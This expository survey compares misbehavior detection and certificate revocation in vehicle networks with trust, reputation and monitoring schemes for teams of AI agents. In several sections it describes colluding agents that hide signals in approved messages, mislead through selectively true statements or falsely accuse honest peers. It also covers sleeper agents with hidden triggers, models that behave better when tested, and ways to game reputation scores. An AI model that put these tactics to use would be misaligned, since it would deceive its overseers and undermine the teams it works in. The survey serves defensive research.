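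### Collusion that the messages do not reveal

Malicious agents can coordinate by hiding signals in messages that follow all the rules, as Yang and colleagues describe in their review of multi-agent security. For instance, a coder and a reviewer could agree that the reviewer will approve any change whose description ends with "minor cleanup". A filter that checks the description would not flag it, and the reviewer's approval would look like independent evidence that the change is sound.

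A test that flags pairs of agents for agreeing suspiciously often would also flag some honest pairs, such as the Google and Writer models in Kim and colleagues' data. Shared errors therefore weaken a vote and also make collusion harder to detect.

Colluding judges can do more damage than colluding voters. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, tested a system in which some agents write answers and others score them from 0 to 100. The colluding judges gave full marks to malicious answers and zero to honest ones. Suppose three honest judges give a good answer 80 and a bad one 30, while two colluders give them 0 and 100. The average score is 48 for the good answer and 58 for the bad one, so the bad answer wins. The median, or middle score, is 80 for the good answer and 30 for the bad one, so the colluders have no effect. If three of the five judges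 colluded, the bad answer would win under the median too.

Agents may not need to lie to mislead others. *Lying with Truths* (2026) is about agents that collude in open channels by manipulating beliefs with true statements. For example, three researcher agents might want a company to drop its payment provider. One reports that the provider had an outage last week, another that it lost a large customer, and the third that its finance chief resigned. All three reports are true, but they leave out that the outage lasted two minutes, the customer went out of business and the finance chief retired. The planner concludes that the provider is failing. Checking each report against its source would turn up no error, and a vote among the three researchers would confirm the false impression.

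*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that manipulation through framing and selective evidence can get past checks on what agents write, and proposes making changes in agents' beliefs auditable. In the example, a record of why the planner changed its mind would show that it relied on three one-sided reports and never looked for evidence in the provider's favor. Someone would still have to notice that omission, and a model's account of its own reasons may be inaccurate.

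### False accusations and the price of making them

When agents can challenge and exclude one another, a rogue agent can falsely accuse an honest one. In a vehicle network, a false accusation may lead others to ignore a car, but the car keeps sending accurate beacons. An accused AI agent may start doing worse work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) documents how agents damage correct work when someone falsely blames them for a problem.

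The test puts the evidence that would clear the agent in a remote system that it cannot access. The agent should leave the work as it is and ask for the evidence. The researchers record whether the agent accepts the blame and whether it changes the work. They then run a fixed series of later events, which succeeds if the work is intact and fails if the agent has weakened it. In the payment team, a rogue research agent might claim that the coding agent's fraud check is blocking genuine orders at the bank. If the coding agent removes the check to be helpful, the attacker has achieved its aim without getting any agent excluded.

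Under Stinger, a car that accuses another must go silent itself, but this does not deter a car with spare identities. An AI agent that can copy itself has the same advantage if each copy gets its own identity. Yang and colleagues point out that when agents can create other agents, a claim that a system tolerates a certain share of malicious members is incomplete unless it defines who counts as a member.

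Paying agents for honest reports has a similar limit. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014), a theoretical study of reputation systems, finds that protection against collusion costs almost nothing when fewer than a third of the participants collude. Once more than half collude, no payment scheme can ensure that honesty is the colluders' best strategy whatever the others do. An attacker facing seven honest agents could gain that majority by making eight copies.

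A system could silence all agents with the same parent once any one of them makes an accusation, so that creating extra copies would bring no extra accusations. But this could also silence honest agents. In a company where one planner starts all the other agents, a single hijacked research agent could silence the whole team by accusing anyone.

Even without copying, the loss of its own voice may not deter a rogue agent. A hijacked agent follows the attacker's instructions and may have no need to be heard after the attack. Stinger would still limit each accuser to one victim, as long as someone outside the team controls the number of identities. But each accusation would seriously harm a small team. A car that loses two neighbors usually has others nearby, whereas a four-agent team that loses its coder and its reviewer can't finish the job. It may be better for an accusation to trigger a check,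 such as rerunning the coder's tests, before anyone is silenced. A rogue agent could then waste the team's time with false accusations, but an accusation alone would not silence an honest member.

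## Reputation scores for vehicles and AI agents

In most of the votes described so far, all members have equal weight. A reputation score gives more weight to members with a good record. It is a number that other members update based on a member's past conduct and use to decide how much to trust that member. For example, a car could act immediately on a warning from a sender whose earlier warnings were accurate, but wait for confirmation if the sender has a poor record.

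Reputation scores work only if someone can later tell whether an act was good or bad, and if past conduct reasonably predicts future conduct. Attackers can interfere with both conditions.

### The beta reputation score

If a member has *r* good acts and *s* bad ones on record, its beta reputation score is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible rate of good conduct is, given the record. The score is the mean of that distribution, assuming every rate was equally likely at the start. A newcomer therefore gets 0.5, and one good act raises the score to 0.67.

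After 98 good acts, the score is 99/100, or 0.99. Ten bad acts in a row lower it only to 99/110, or 0.90, and it would take 98 bad acts to lower it to 0.5. A long record makes the score stable but slow to reflect a change in behavior.

The usual remedy is to forget old acts gradually. Before adding each new act, the receiver multiplies both *r* and *s* by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, an act counts for about a third of its original weight after ten more acts, and the whole record can never count for more than ten acts. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this for AI agents that negotiate with one another.

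| Record | Score without forgetting | Score with a factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 98 good acts | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Then ten bad acts | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Then ten good acts | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Forgetting lets the receiver notice the bad acts much sooner, but it also lets the attacker regain most of its lost reputation with only ten good acts.

A single number also hides how much evidence there is. A car with no record and a car with 50 good and 50 bad acts both score 0.5. Subjective logic, a method developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, keeps the two apart. As He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, explain, it treats trust as a combination of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In its basic form these are

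belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1, and belief plus half of the uncertainty equals the beta score. The car with no record has an uncertainty of 1, while the car with the mixed record has 0.49 belief, 0.49 disbelief and only 0.02 uncertainty. A receiver could slow down when a stranger warns of ice, but pay less attention to a car it knows is wrong half the time.

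### Scoring cars, or scoring what they report

VEBAS, the 2008 proposal that combined several plausibility checks, turned their results into a rating for each nearby car. Some checks could raise a sender's rating. For example, one check favored senders that had moved far enough while in radio range, because they were unlikely to be transmitters hidden at the roadside. Receivers gave recent results more weight than old ones.

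A rating built this way misses whatever the underlying checks miss. If a car adds a constant offset to all its reported positions, it passes the speed check every time, so each false beacon improves its rating.

Also in 2008, Raya and colleagues argued in *On Data-Centric Trust Establishment in Ephemeral Ad Hoc Networks* that cars meet too briefly for trust in the sender to be enough. In their scheme, the receiver evaluates the reported event instead. It weights each report by factors such as the type of sender and how close the sender is to the event, then combines all the reports about that event. The methods they tried for combining reports included Bayes' rule.

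Suppose three ordinary cars report ice on a bridge and a police car reports that the bridge is clear. The receiver assumes that ordinary cars are right 60% of the time and police cars 95% of the time, and that ice and no ice were equally likely beforehand. The odds of ice are then

(0.6/0.4)³ × (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.18,

which is a probability of about 15%. A simple vote would have gone three to one for ice.

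The receiver doesn't need a history of any particular car. But the calculation treats the reports as independent, so eight ordinary cars would be enough to outweigh the police car and raise the probability of ice to 57%. The eight reports could come from accomplices or from a single attacker with eight certificates.

### How attackers get around a score

An attacker can alternate between good and bad behavior. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a car's score stays between 0.71 and 0.78 if it lies in every fifth message, and never falls below 0.6 if it lies in every third. A receiver that ignores senders below 0.5 would keep accepting messages from both cars indefinitely. A higher threshold would exclude them, but it would also exclude honest cars with unreliable sensors.

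Attackers can also abuse the system by submitting false ratings. Suppose a receiver has recorded five good acts by an honest car, which gives it a score of 0.86. If three accomplices each claim to have observed ten bad acts by that car and the receiver counts their claims in full, the score drops to 0.16. The receiver can give less weight to ratings from cars with low scores of their own, but this doesn't help against an attacker that sends accurate beacons and lies only in its ratings.

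A car with a bad score can also reset it by changing its pseudonym certificate. *Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* (Hasan, Mohan and colleagues, 2020) describes a US standard under which a car switches certificates after a variable length of time and randomizes other entries in its messages that could identify it. If newcomers start at 0.5, every car with a lower score gains from the switch, and honest cars lose their good record. Starting newcomers at 0.1 would remove the attacker's gain, but receivers would then ignore honest cars after each switch. Carrying the score over to the new certificate would let others track the car.

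Many encounters are too short to produce a reliable score. Two oncoming cars may be in radio range for 11 seconds. At one beacon per second, a car whose beacons are all accurate would score 12/13, or 0.92, but an attacker can easily send 11 accurate beacons before a false warning. Scoring warnings separately would work better, but the receiver may never get more than one warning from that car, and it learns whether the warning was true only after deciding what to do.

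Honest cars can also lose their scores without any attack, as they did when radio noise upset the signal-strength check described earlier.

### A simulated market with cheats

*Ev-Trust* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these tricks in a simulated market where AI agents bought and sold answers to common-sense questions. The market started with 100 agents and ran for 100 rounds, with new agents joining every round. Some sellers mixed fraud with honest work to protect their scores, and some buyers gave reversed ratings.

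In the Ev-Trust system, a buyer agent updates its trust in a seller agent using two measurements. The first is how closely the seller's answer matches the request, which counts as zero if the answer breaks an explicit requirement, such as a required format. The second is how far the answer departs from the seller's usual answers, because a sudden change may mean the seller has started committing fraud. The buyer then uses Bayes' rule to calculate its new level of trust. If the two measurements together are four times as likely from an honest seller as from a dishonest one, trust rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The buyer also takes other agents' opinions into account, multiplying each opinion by its trust in the agent that holds it.

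The table compares Ev-Trust with a beta score. It gives the share of all interactions that involved each type of cheat, so lower is better.

| Type of agent | Beta score | Ev-Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers that give reversed ratings | 24.1% | 3.1% |
| Sellers that mix fraud with honest work | 17.0% | 9.5% |
| Sellers that save money by doing poor work | 15.8% | 14.2% |
| Sellers that act at random | 5.8% | 10.5% |

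The first row overstates Ev-Trust's advantage because the beta version in this test rated only sellers, so buyers could give false ratings without affecting their own standing. The second row is a fairer test of how Ev-Trust handles sellers whose conduct alternates, and it nearly halved their share. It made little difference to consistently mediocre sellers.

High-quality work rose from 79% to 98% of interactions under Ev-Trust, and from 57% to 59% under the beta score. The two markets were already far apart in the first round, so the scoring method can't explain the whole difference at the end.

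In round 60, the researchers also added a wave of malicious agents equal to 30% of the population. Trust values in the Ev-Trust market recovered, while the other methods struggled to restore accurate values. This result is also relevant to attackers that return under new names, since they look the same as malicious newcomers.

Ev-Trust is also meant to make honesty pay. Wang and colleagues prove that a small number of cheats cannot take over an honest market if honest buyers do better than dishonest ones and

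*α* × *p* × *g* > *c* − *δ*.

Here *c* is the cost of good work, *δ* is the expected penalty for fraud, *p* is the price that a trusted seller can charge, *g* is how much trust raises a seller's chance of being chosen, and *α* is the importance of future business. If good work costs 4, the penalty is 1, the price is 10 and trust raises the chance by 0.2, *α* must be above 1.5. If the scores become less accurate and *g* drops to 0.1, *α* must be above 3.

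The proof applies to sellers that want more business. A hijacked agent serves an attacker who may not care whether anyone hires it again. In that case, *α* is effectively zero and only the penalty could deter fraud.

### Scoring agents by what they write

Reputation scores require someone to judge whether each act is good or bad, which is hard when the party being judged has better information. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* models this in a simulated online market, where only the seller knows a product's quality and buyers have to rely on advertising and reputation. Two systems for AI teams try to avoid this problem by judging an agent's messages directly.

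A-Trust, a system by He and colleagues, screens messages between agents using attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that set how strongly it draws on each part of its input. A separate model reads every message, and six small classifiers examine that model's attention weights to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The system drops any message that a classifier flags.

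A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages in the main tests and flagged 7% to 10% of messages from tasks the team had solved correctly without an attack. Directly asking a model to rate the messages caught only 50% to 68% of the malicious ones. A-Trust does not depend on an honest majority. Even when three of a team's four agents were malicious, it caught at least 75% of their messages, although false alarms rose to about 15%.

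The system also keeps a record for each agent. If it has flagged more than 80% of an agent's messages over the last 20 queries, it removes that agent. This rule removed every malicious agent in the tests and no honest ones.

The attackers in those tests misbehaved persistently. Under the same rule, an agent whose honest messages passed the filter could attack in 16 of every 20 queries and stay in the team, even if the filter caught every attack. He and colleagues argue that the message filter would stop agents that first behave well to build trust and then attack. They did not test this, and a filter that misses 10% to 23% of malicious messages would eventually let through some of a patient attacker's messages.

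*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) is a stricter system for debates. In each round, every protected agent uses a small model to score the answers it receives. The agent then ignores a preset number of the lowest-scoring members for the rest of the debate, but other agents can still listen to them.

An agent gets no credit for its answers in earlier rounds, so it cannot build a good reputation and then exploit it. But one poor answer can lead other agents to ignore an honest agent permanently. Because some answer always ranks last, a protected agent would cut off honest members even in a team with no attackers.

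In tests with five honest and three malicious agents, SentinelNet classified 86% to 92% of the agents correctly, and wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of the honest ones. By the third round, the teams answered 83% to 94% of questions correctly, compared with 97% to 98% without an attack. Feng and Pan argue that their system would also catch agents that introduce small distortions gradually, but they did not test this claim either.

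### Scoring agents by the team's results

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start from the quality of the team's final answer. Every agent begins with a credibility score, for example 0.5. A judge gives the answer a reward *R* between −1 and 1, and each agent's score *C* becomes

*C* × (1 + *η* × *k* × *R*),

where *k* is the agent's contribution to the answer and *η* sets how fast scores change. If *η* is 0.5 and an agent with a score of 0.5 has a contribution of 0.4, a perfect answer raises its score to 0.6 and a terrible one lowers it to 0.4. The team gives more weight to high-scoring agents when it puts together its next answer.

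Working out each agent's contribution is the hard part. If the agents answer separately, the system can use the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the agents' answers one at a time, measures how much each one changes the reward, and averages this over every possible order. If the agents talk to one another, leaving one out would change what the others say, so a language model estimates the contributions from the conversation instead.

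The researchers tested teams in which three of the five agents were malicious. On school mathematics, a team of Qwen models got 75.5% of the answers right with credibility scores, about ten percentage points more than without them. But a simple majority vote did better on that dataset, even though most of the voters were malicious. The honest agents sometimes persuaded the malicious ones to give the right answer, so the attack was not very strong.

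The results depended heavily on the judge. When a small Llama model replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 54%. On a sample of 50 coding problems, a single agent solved 32% before any discussion, while teams with credibility scores solved 12% to 16%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a more capable judge is available, it may be better to have that model do the task directly.

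### Punishing bad acts more than rewarding good ones

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense against *sleeper agents*, which behave normally until a trigger appears. A small model screens each instruction one agent sends another. If the instruction may be harmful, a jury of other agents votes on whether to block it. Each vote counts in proportion to the juror's trust score and stated confidence.

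The result of the check then updates the sender's score. DynaTrust uses a beta score in which a bad act counts many times as much as a good one. If it counts ten times as much, a single bad act after 98 good ones lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.90, a drop that takes ten bad acts under the ordinary formula. If the score falls below 0.3, the system isolates the agent and replaces it with a new copy that has the same role but none of its memory.

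Li and colleagues tested this on coding tasks, with one attack for every five normal tasks. The table gives averages over four agent frameworks and five language models.

| Defense | Attacks blocked | Normal tasks wrongly flagged | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 85.4% |
| Isolate an agent after one failed check | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

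DynaTrust blocked nearly as many attacks as the strict rule, with almost no loss of useful work. Removing the evolving score while keeping the screening and the jury lowered the share of attacks blocked from 85%–99% to 75%–88%, depending on the framework and model.

However, relying on the score was a slow way to remove an attacker. In a longer run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, a sleeper agent's score dropped after attacks at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered each time. The system isolated the agent only at turn 69. The jury could still block individual attacks in the meantime, but the agent had many chances to find one the jury would miss.

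A heavier penalty would speed this up but would also lower honest agents' scores. Suppose an honest agent's instructions fail the check 2.2% of the time. If each failure counts as much as ten good acts, the agent's score will settle at about 0.82. If each counts as much as 100, it will settle at about 0.31, barely above the threshold for isolation, and a few unlucky failures would push it below.

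Li and colleagues acknowledge that malicious agents could protect one another in the jury's vote if they made up most of the experts in one field.

### A correct score that nobody uses

Sarker and colleagues found that agents can identify a saboteur and still fail to act on it. In their experiments, five AI agents negotiate over a series of projects, and one of them secretly wants every negotiation to fail. A deal needs four of the five votes, so the saboteur has to get at least one honest agent to vote no to block it.

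After each negotiation, every agent assesses the others. In the beta version, each agent counts good acts, such as a compromise that another party confirms, and bad ones, such as withdrawing support without explanation. Ordinary software then calculates the scores. The agents carry the scores, but not the transcripts, into the next negotiation.

The scores identified the saboteur within a few games, but agents that only received the scores did not reach significantly more agreements than agents without them. When the instructions also explained how to use the scores, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points. A car's software can apply a fixed rule such as "ignore senders below 0.5", but a language model may still be convinced by a sender with a low score. For important decisions, it seems safer to have ordinary software enforce the threshold.

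### Agents that wait until the stakes rise

Suppose an agent correctly handles 98 payments of $10 each and then diverts one of $10,000. At the moment of the theft its score is 0.99, because the formula counts acts regardless of their size. Counting every $10 as one act would lower the score to 0.09, but only after the theft.

None of the main experiments with A-Trust, Ev-Trust, SentinelNet, credibility scoring or DynaTrust includes an agent that behaves well until it can gain enough by misbehaving. DynaTrust's sleeper agents come closest, but particular patterns in a request trigger them, regardless of the amount at stake. DynaTrust can give more weight to acts in critical tasks, such as writing code, which makes it harder to earn trust through trivial work. Some of Ev-Trust's sellers mix honest work with fraud, but its proof doesn't cover a single fraud worth far more than a normal sale.

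One answer is to rely on reputation only when little is at stake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes how ERC-8004, a blockchain protocol for AI agents that do business with strangers, takes this approach. Customer ratings are enough for minor tasks. For major ones, the protocol provides for stronger evidence, such as a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the result, or having others repeat the work with their own money at risk if they report falsely.

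A simpler rule would limit each transaction to the total value the agent has already handled correctly. The agent in the example could then steal at most $980 in its next transaction. An attacker could still raise its limit by trading with accomplices, so the total should include only work for customers known to be independent.

### What the score describes

A car's hardware and software seldom change from one minute to the next, so its record describes roughly the same machine. An AI agent's behavior depends on its model, instructions, memory, tools and whatever it has just read, and any of these can change between two messages. An agent named "researcher" may therefore keep its score when little else about it is the same.

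If a company updates the model behind the agent, the old record describes a different system. Keeping the score could mislead the team, but resetting it to 0.5 would discard evidence that may still be relevant. One compromise is to apply forgetting at each change instead of at each act. If the team multiplies a record of 98 good acts by 0.1 after an update, the score drops from 0.99 to 0.92. More importantly, ten bad acts would then lower it to 0.50, compared with 0.90 if the record had been kept in full.

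This doesn't work for a poisoned document, because nobody announces that the agent has read one. In the payment example, the researcher may have written 98 accurate summaries before it opens the page with the hidden instruction, so its score is still 0.99 when it passes the instruction on. Data-centric trust suits this case better, since the planner can consider where information came from as well as who delivered it. An instruction from a stranger's web page would get little trust, however reliable the researcher had been.

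Copying agents also complicates scoring because, as Yang and colleagues note, a system has to define how new agents inherit trust. DynaTrust gives its replacement agents a clean score. That makes sense if the problem was in the old agent's memory, which the replacement does not receive. If the problem is in the model, the replacement has it too, and the defense has in effect given the attacker a new identity. In the long test run, the replacement's score reached about 0.95 within a few turns.

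Pooling the records of all agents that share a model would avoid this and let a team use one agent's misconduct to judge the rest. But if a web page that only one agent had read caused the misconduct, the team would lose trust in many sound agents.

### Testing an agent many times before use

Developers can build an AI agent's record before it sends its first real message, which is a large advantage over cars. They can restore the agent to the same starting state and run it thousands of times, with and without a hidden instruction in its input, and can repeat the tests after every update. A car builds its record one encounter at a time, and nobody can put it back in the same situation to find out whether it would send false information again.

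If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its failure rate on such tests is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.03%. This is far more evidence than a passing car could provide in 11 seconds, and it would be useful against faults and common attacks. But an agent with a 0.03% failure rate could still fail 300 times in a million messages.

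The figure applies only if real use resembles the tests. An agent with a secret trigger will pass all 10,000 tests if none contains the trigger. A misaligned model might also behave better when it recognizes a test. Repeating the tests doesn't help with either problem, because every run differs from real use in the same way. The tests would help more if they were varied, included high-stakes tasks and were hard to distinguish from real work.

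Test results should count less than conduct in real use. If a team enters 10,000 clean tests into the beta formula as 10,000 good acts, five bad acts in real use leave the agent's score at 0.999. If the team counts those tests as only 20 good acts, the agent starts at 0.95, and the same five bad acts lower its score to 0.78.

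## Reporting a vehicle and revoking its certificates

A vote or a reputation score affects only how nearby cars treat a suspect, which can drive on and deceive others elsewhere. To make every vehicle stop accepting the suspect's messages, an authority has to revoke its certificates. This is difficult because each car has many pseudonym certificates, none of which identifies the car.

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a US system designed to solve this problem. The system divides the work among several organizations, so that at least two of them would have to collude to track a car. Its designers planned for 300 million vehicles and about 300 billion certificates a year. The largest comparable system they knew of, for payment cards, issued fewer than 10 billion.

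### One case from report to revocation

In an example from Brecht and colleagues, a car reports a position three meters to the left of its true one. The false position is in the path of oncoming cars, which warn their drivers of a collision. One of these cars detects that the warning is false and stores the messages that caused it.

This witness puts the messages and their attached certificates into a report, signs it, and encrypts it for the *misbehavior authority*, the organization that investigates reports and decides which devices to revoke. The report first passes through a proxy that hides the witness's network address. A registration authority then shuffles it with reports from other cars so that the misbehavior authority can't work out the witness's route from a series of reports.

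More reports arrive, but they name different certificates because the suspect has changed its pseudonym. To find out whether all the reports concern one car, the misbehavior authority uses the *linkage value*, a number in each certificate. It sends these values to the authority that issued the certificates, which returns the two encrypted components of each value. Two separate linkage authorities created these components, and either can answer yes or no when asked whether two certificates belong to the same device.

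If the misbehavior authority decides to revoke the car, it asks the issuing authority for a digital fingerprint of the original certificate request and passes it to the registration authority. The registration authority uses the fingerprint to find the car's enrollment certificate, the long-term credential used to request pseudonyms, and puts it on an internal blacklist so the car can't get new certificates. It doesn't reveal this credential to the misbehavior authority, and provides only references that the linkage authorities can use to look up the secret numbers linked to the car's pseudonyms. The misbehavior authority publishes these numbers in a signed revocation list, which other cars use to recognize and reject the revoked car's messages.

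| Organization | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Which device requested certificates | What the certificates contain |
| Issuing authority | What each certificate contains | Which device received it, and which certificates belong together |
| Each linkage authority | Half of the numbers that link a device's certificates | The other half |
| Misbehavior authority | The reported certificates and, after revocation, how to recognize the device's later ones | The device's enrollment certificate |

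The misbehavior authority could still abuse the system by asking about large numbers of innocent cars. Brecht and colleagues therefore recommend that the issuing and linkage authorities accept only signed requests, limit how many they answer, and keep logs for regular audits.

### What a report has to prove

The European standard for misbehavior reports, ETSI TS 103 759, requires each report to identify the witness and the suspect by their pseudonym certificates, name the checks that the suspect failed, and include the original messages. The misbehavior authority can then repeat the checks. The report also states when the witness created it and where the witness made its last observation.

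The evidence a report must include depends on which check the vehicle failed. If a car claims an impossible speed, the message containing that claim is enough. If two of its beacons contradict each other, the report must include both. If a beacon contradicts a map or a radar measurement, the report may also have to refer to the map or include the measurement.

These differences affect how easily an attacker could frame an honest car. The suspect signs its messages, so an attacker can't invent an impossible speed or a pair of contradictory beacons. But the witness supplies the radar measurement and could make it up. An attacker could also claim the same position as an honest car and have an accomplice report the conflict. In the example, the suspect's beacons are consistent with one another, so the case depends largely on the witnesses' measurements. The authority would therefore need several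 independent witnesses.

An attacker with 20 valid certificates could pose as 20 witnesses. The misbehavior authority could in principle expose this by asking a linkage authority whether the reports all came from one device, as it does with suspects.

Under ETSI's standard, a car can send a report over the cellular network or through a roadside unit, but it doesn't have to report in real time and may wait until it reaches a home Wi-Fi network, a charging station or a repair shop. ETSI also says cars should not send repetitive reports about the same event, since a single attacker might fail a check several times a second.

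### How one entry covers thousands of certificates

At 20 certificates a week, a three-year supply is 3,120 per car. Listing them all by 8-byte identifiers would take about 25 KB per car, or 250 MB for 10,000 revoked cars. With linkage values, a list of 10,000 cars takes about 400 KB, or 40 bytes per car.

Each linkage authority starts with a secret random number for the car, called a seed, and calculates a new seed every week:

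*s*(*i*) = *H*(*s*(*i* − 1)),

where *i* is the week and *H* is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. (The real formula also includes the authority's identifier.) Anyone who has the seed for week 60 can calculate the seed for week 61, but not the one for week 59.

From each week's seed, the authority derives 20 numbers, one for each certificate. The issuing authority combines the two linkage authorities' numbers to get the linkage value:

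*v*(*i*, *j*) = *p*₁(*i*, *j*) ⊕ *p*₂(*i*, *j*),

where *j* is the certificate's number within the week. The symbol ⊕ means that the result has a 1 wherever the two numbers have different binary digits, and a 0 wherever they match. For example, 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. The real numbers have 72 digits. Knowing only the first number doesn't help to recognize the result, because the second could be anything.

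If the misbehavior authority revokes the car in week 60 of 156, it publishes both seeds for that week. Receivers use them to calculate the linkage values for week 60 and every later week, which covers 1,940 certificates over 97 weeks. The 1,180 certificates from the first 59 weeks remain unlinkable, so the revocation does not expose the trips on which the car used them.

The protection of past trips is nearly complete, but the seed covers all of week 60, so anyone who recorded the car's messages earlier that week can now link them. Anyone can also track the car in later weeks if it keeps broadcasting with its revoked certificates.

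Receivers also have to calculate 200,000 linkage values each week for a list of 10,000 cars, although they can do this in advance. Two cars may get the same linkage value by chance, but Brecht and colleagues estimate that this would affect a revocation less than once a century.

### Why a car has 20 valid certificates at once

An earlier US pilot used certificates that were valid one at a time, for five minutes each. This prevented a car from using two identities at once, but it required 105,120 certificates a year, or more than 300,000 for three years. Storing that many in a car was too expensive, and most would have gone unused, since the average American commutes for less than an hour a day.

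The later design gives a car at least 20 certificates that are valid for the same week, and the car switches between them. If a car with 20 certificates drives for an hour a day and switches every five minutes, it uses each one about four times a week. An eavesdropper can link those four short periods to one another, but not to the rest of the week's driving or to other weeks. With only two certificates a week, the car would use each about 42 times, and an eavesdropper could piece together much more of its movements.

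The larger supply also makes a Sybil attack stronger, since 20 identities are enough to outvote the honest cars in most neighborhoods.

Linkage values limit how long an attacker can pose as 20 cars. A linkage authority can confirm that the 20 cars are a single device, and one entry on the revocation list removes them all. Until then, nearby cars cannot use linkage values to detect the deception.

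### Four ways to revoke

The authority can send other cars a list of revoked certificates, either in full or compressed. It can also refuse to issue the suspect new certificates, or order a trusted chip in the suspect's car to stop signing messages. The delays below are measured from the authority's decision to revoke.

| Method | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast list | Hours in a simulated city, with no upper limit for cars out of contact | The list grows with the number of revoked cars |
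| Compressed list | Also depends on when cars receive it | Cars reject some honest certificates |
| Refusal of new certificates | Up to a week with a week's supply | The attacker can continue until its supply expires |
| Command to a trusted chip | At most 60 seconds in one tested design | Needs a secure chip and regular contact |

Roadside units, satellite radio and cellular networks can all distribute a list of revoked certificates, and cars can pass it on to one another. Brecht and colleagues cite a simulation in which a single roadside unit supplied the area of Zurich within a few hours because cars shared the list as they met. But a car that misses the update will keep accepting the attacker's messages. Khodaei and Papadimitratos wrote in *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020) that there was still no consensus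 on how to distribute these lists.

**Compressed lists.** Raya and colleagues, who designed LEAVE, also proposed compressing the list with a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. For each revoked certificate, several hash functions pick positions in the row, and the authority sets those bits to 1. A receiver rejects a certificate if all of its positions contain a 1. It will never accept a revoked certificate, but it will reject a valid one if all of its bits were set to 1 for other certificates.

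With *b* bits per revoked certificate and *h* hash functions, the share of honest certificates that receivers reject is about

(1 − *e*^(−*h*/*b*))^*h*.

For 10,000 revoked cars with 20 certificates each, a filter with 10 bits per certificate takes up 250 KB. With seven hash functions, it wrongly rejects about 0.8% of honest certificates, so about 15% of honest cars would have at least one of their 20 certificates rejected. Doubling the filter to 500 KB and using 14 hash functions would reduce this to about 0.13% of cars, which is still about 400,000 in a fleet of 300 million.

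An honest car could check its own certificates against the filter and avoid using any that match. But the filter covers only one week, while a 400 KB list with linkage seeds covers all later weeks and almost never affects an honest car.

**Refusal of new certificates.** If the authority stops issuing certificates to the car, other vehicles don't need a list of revoked ones. *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) explains that the European standards take this approach. But the car can still use the certificates it already has. With a week's supply, an attacker can continue for up to a week, or three and a half days on average if the decision comes at a random time. With a three-year supply, that could be up to three years, which is why the US design combines refusal with a list.

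A smaller supply would shorten the gap, but cars would have to connect more often. One compromise is to store years of locked certificates in the car and require a new activation code for each period. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) notes that this scales well, because other cars don't have to process a longer list each time an authority suspends a car. Reinstating a car is also easy, since it only needs its code. However, a suspended car can still use any certificates it has already unlocked.

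**Commands to a trusted chip.** In the REWIRE scheme, the authority broadcasts an order that names the suspect's pseudonym. A secure chip in the suspect's car recognizes the pseudonym as its own and deletes all its credentials. An attacker that controls the rest of the car can prevent the deletion by blocking the order before it reaches the chip.

Scopelliti and colleagues designed a scheme in which blocking the order doesn't help the attacker. The authority regularly broadcasts a signed message, called a heartbeat, that contains the current time and a list of pseudonyms to revoke. The chip timestamps every message it signs, but it gets the time only from heartbeats. If the attacker passes on a heartbeat that lists one of the car's pseudonyms, the chip stops signing. If the attacker blocks the heartbeats, the chip's clock stops, and other cars soon reject its messages as too old.

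Suppose receivers reject messages more than 30 seconds old, and the authority orders a revocation at noon. Every later heartbeat lists the attacker's pseudonym, so the attacker's chip cannot advance its clock past noon without revoking itself. An honest receiver rejects the attacker's messages once its own clock passes 12:00:30. That clock may be up to 30 seconds slow, so the last receivers stop accepting the messages at 12:01:00. In general, the maximum delay is twice the permitted message age.

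The chip also locks itself if it receives any message dated more than 30 seconds ahead of its own clock, so the attacker can't wait for its pseudonym to disappear from the heartbeats and then resume. The authority can therefore remove each pseudonym from the list after 30 seconds, which keeps the list short. In a calculation with 800 pseudonyms, the list almost always had fewer than 17 entries, even when attackers made up 20% of the network.

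The researchers proved the time limit with a formal verification tool and then simulated 400 vehicles, 10% of them malicious. They deliberately made the network unreliable, so only 20% of heartbeats arrived without delay. The maximum permitted delay was 60 seconds.

| Situation | Median delay |
|---|---|
| The revoked car passes on every heartbeat | 17 s |
| The revoked car blocks heartbeats that name it | 32 s |
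| The revoked car blocks them, but receivers also check the list | 20 s |

These figures exclude cases in which other cars had stopped accepting the suspect car's messages before the revocation order. When the suspect car blocked heartbeats, 99% of revocations took effect within 40 seconds.

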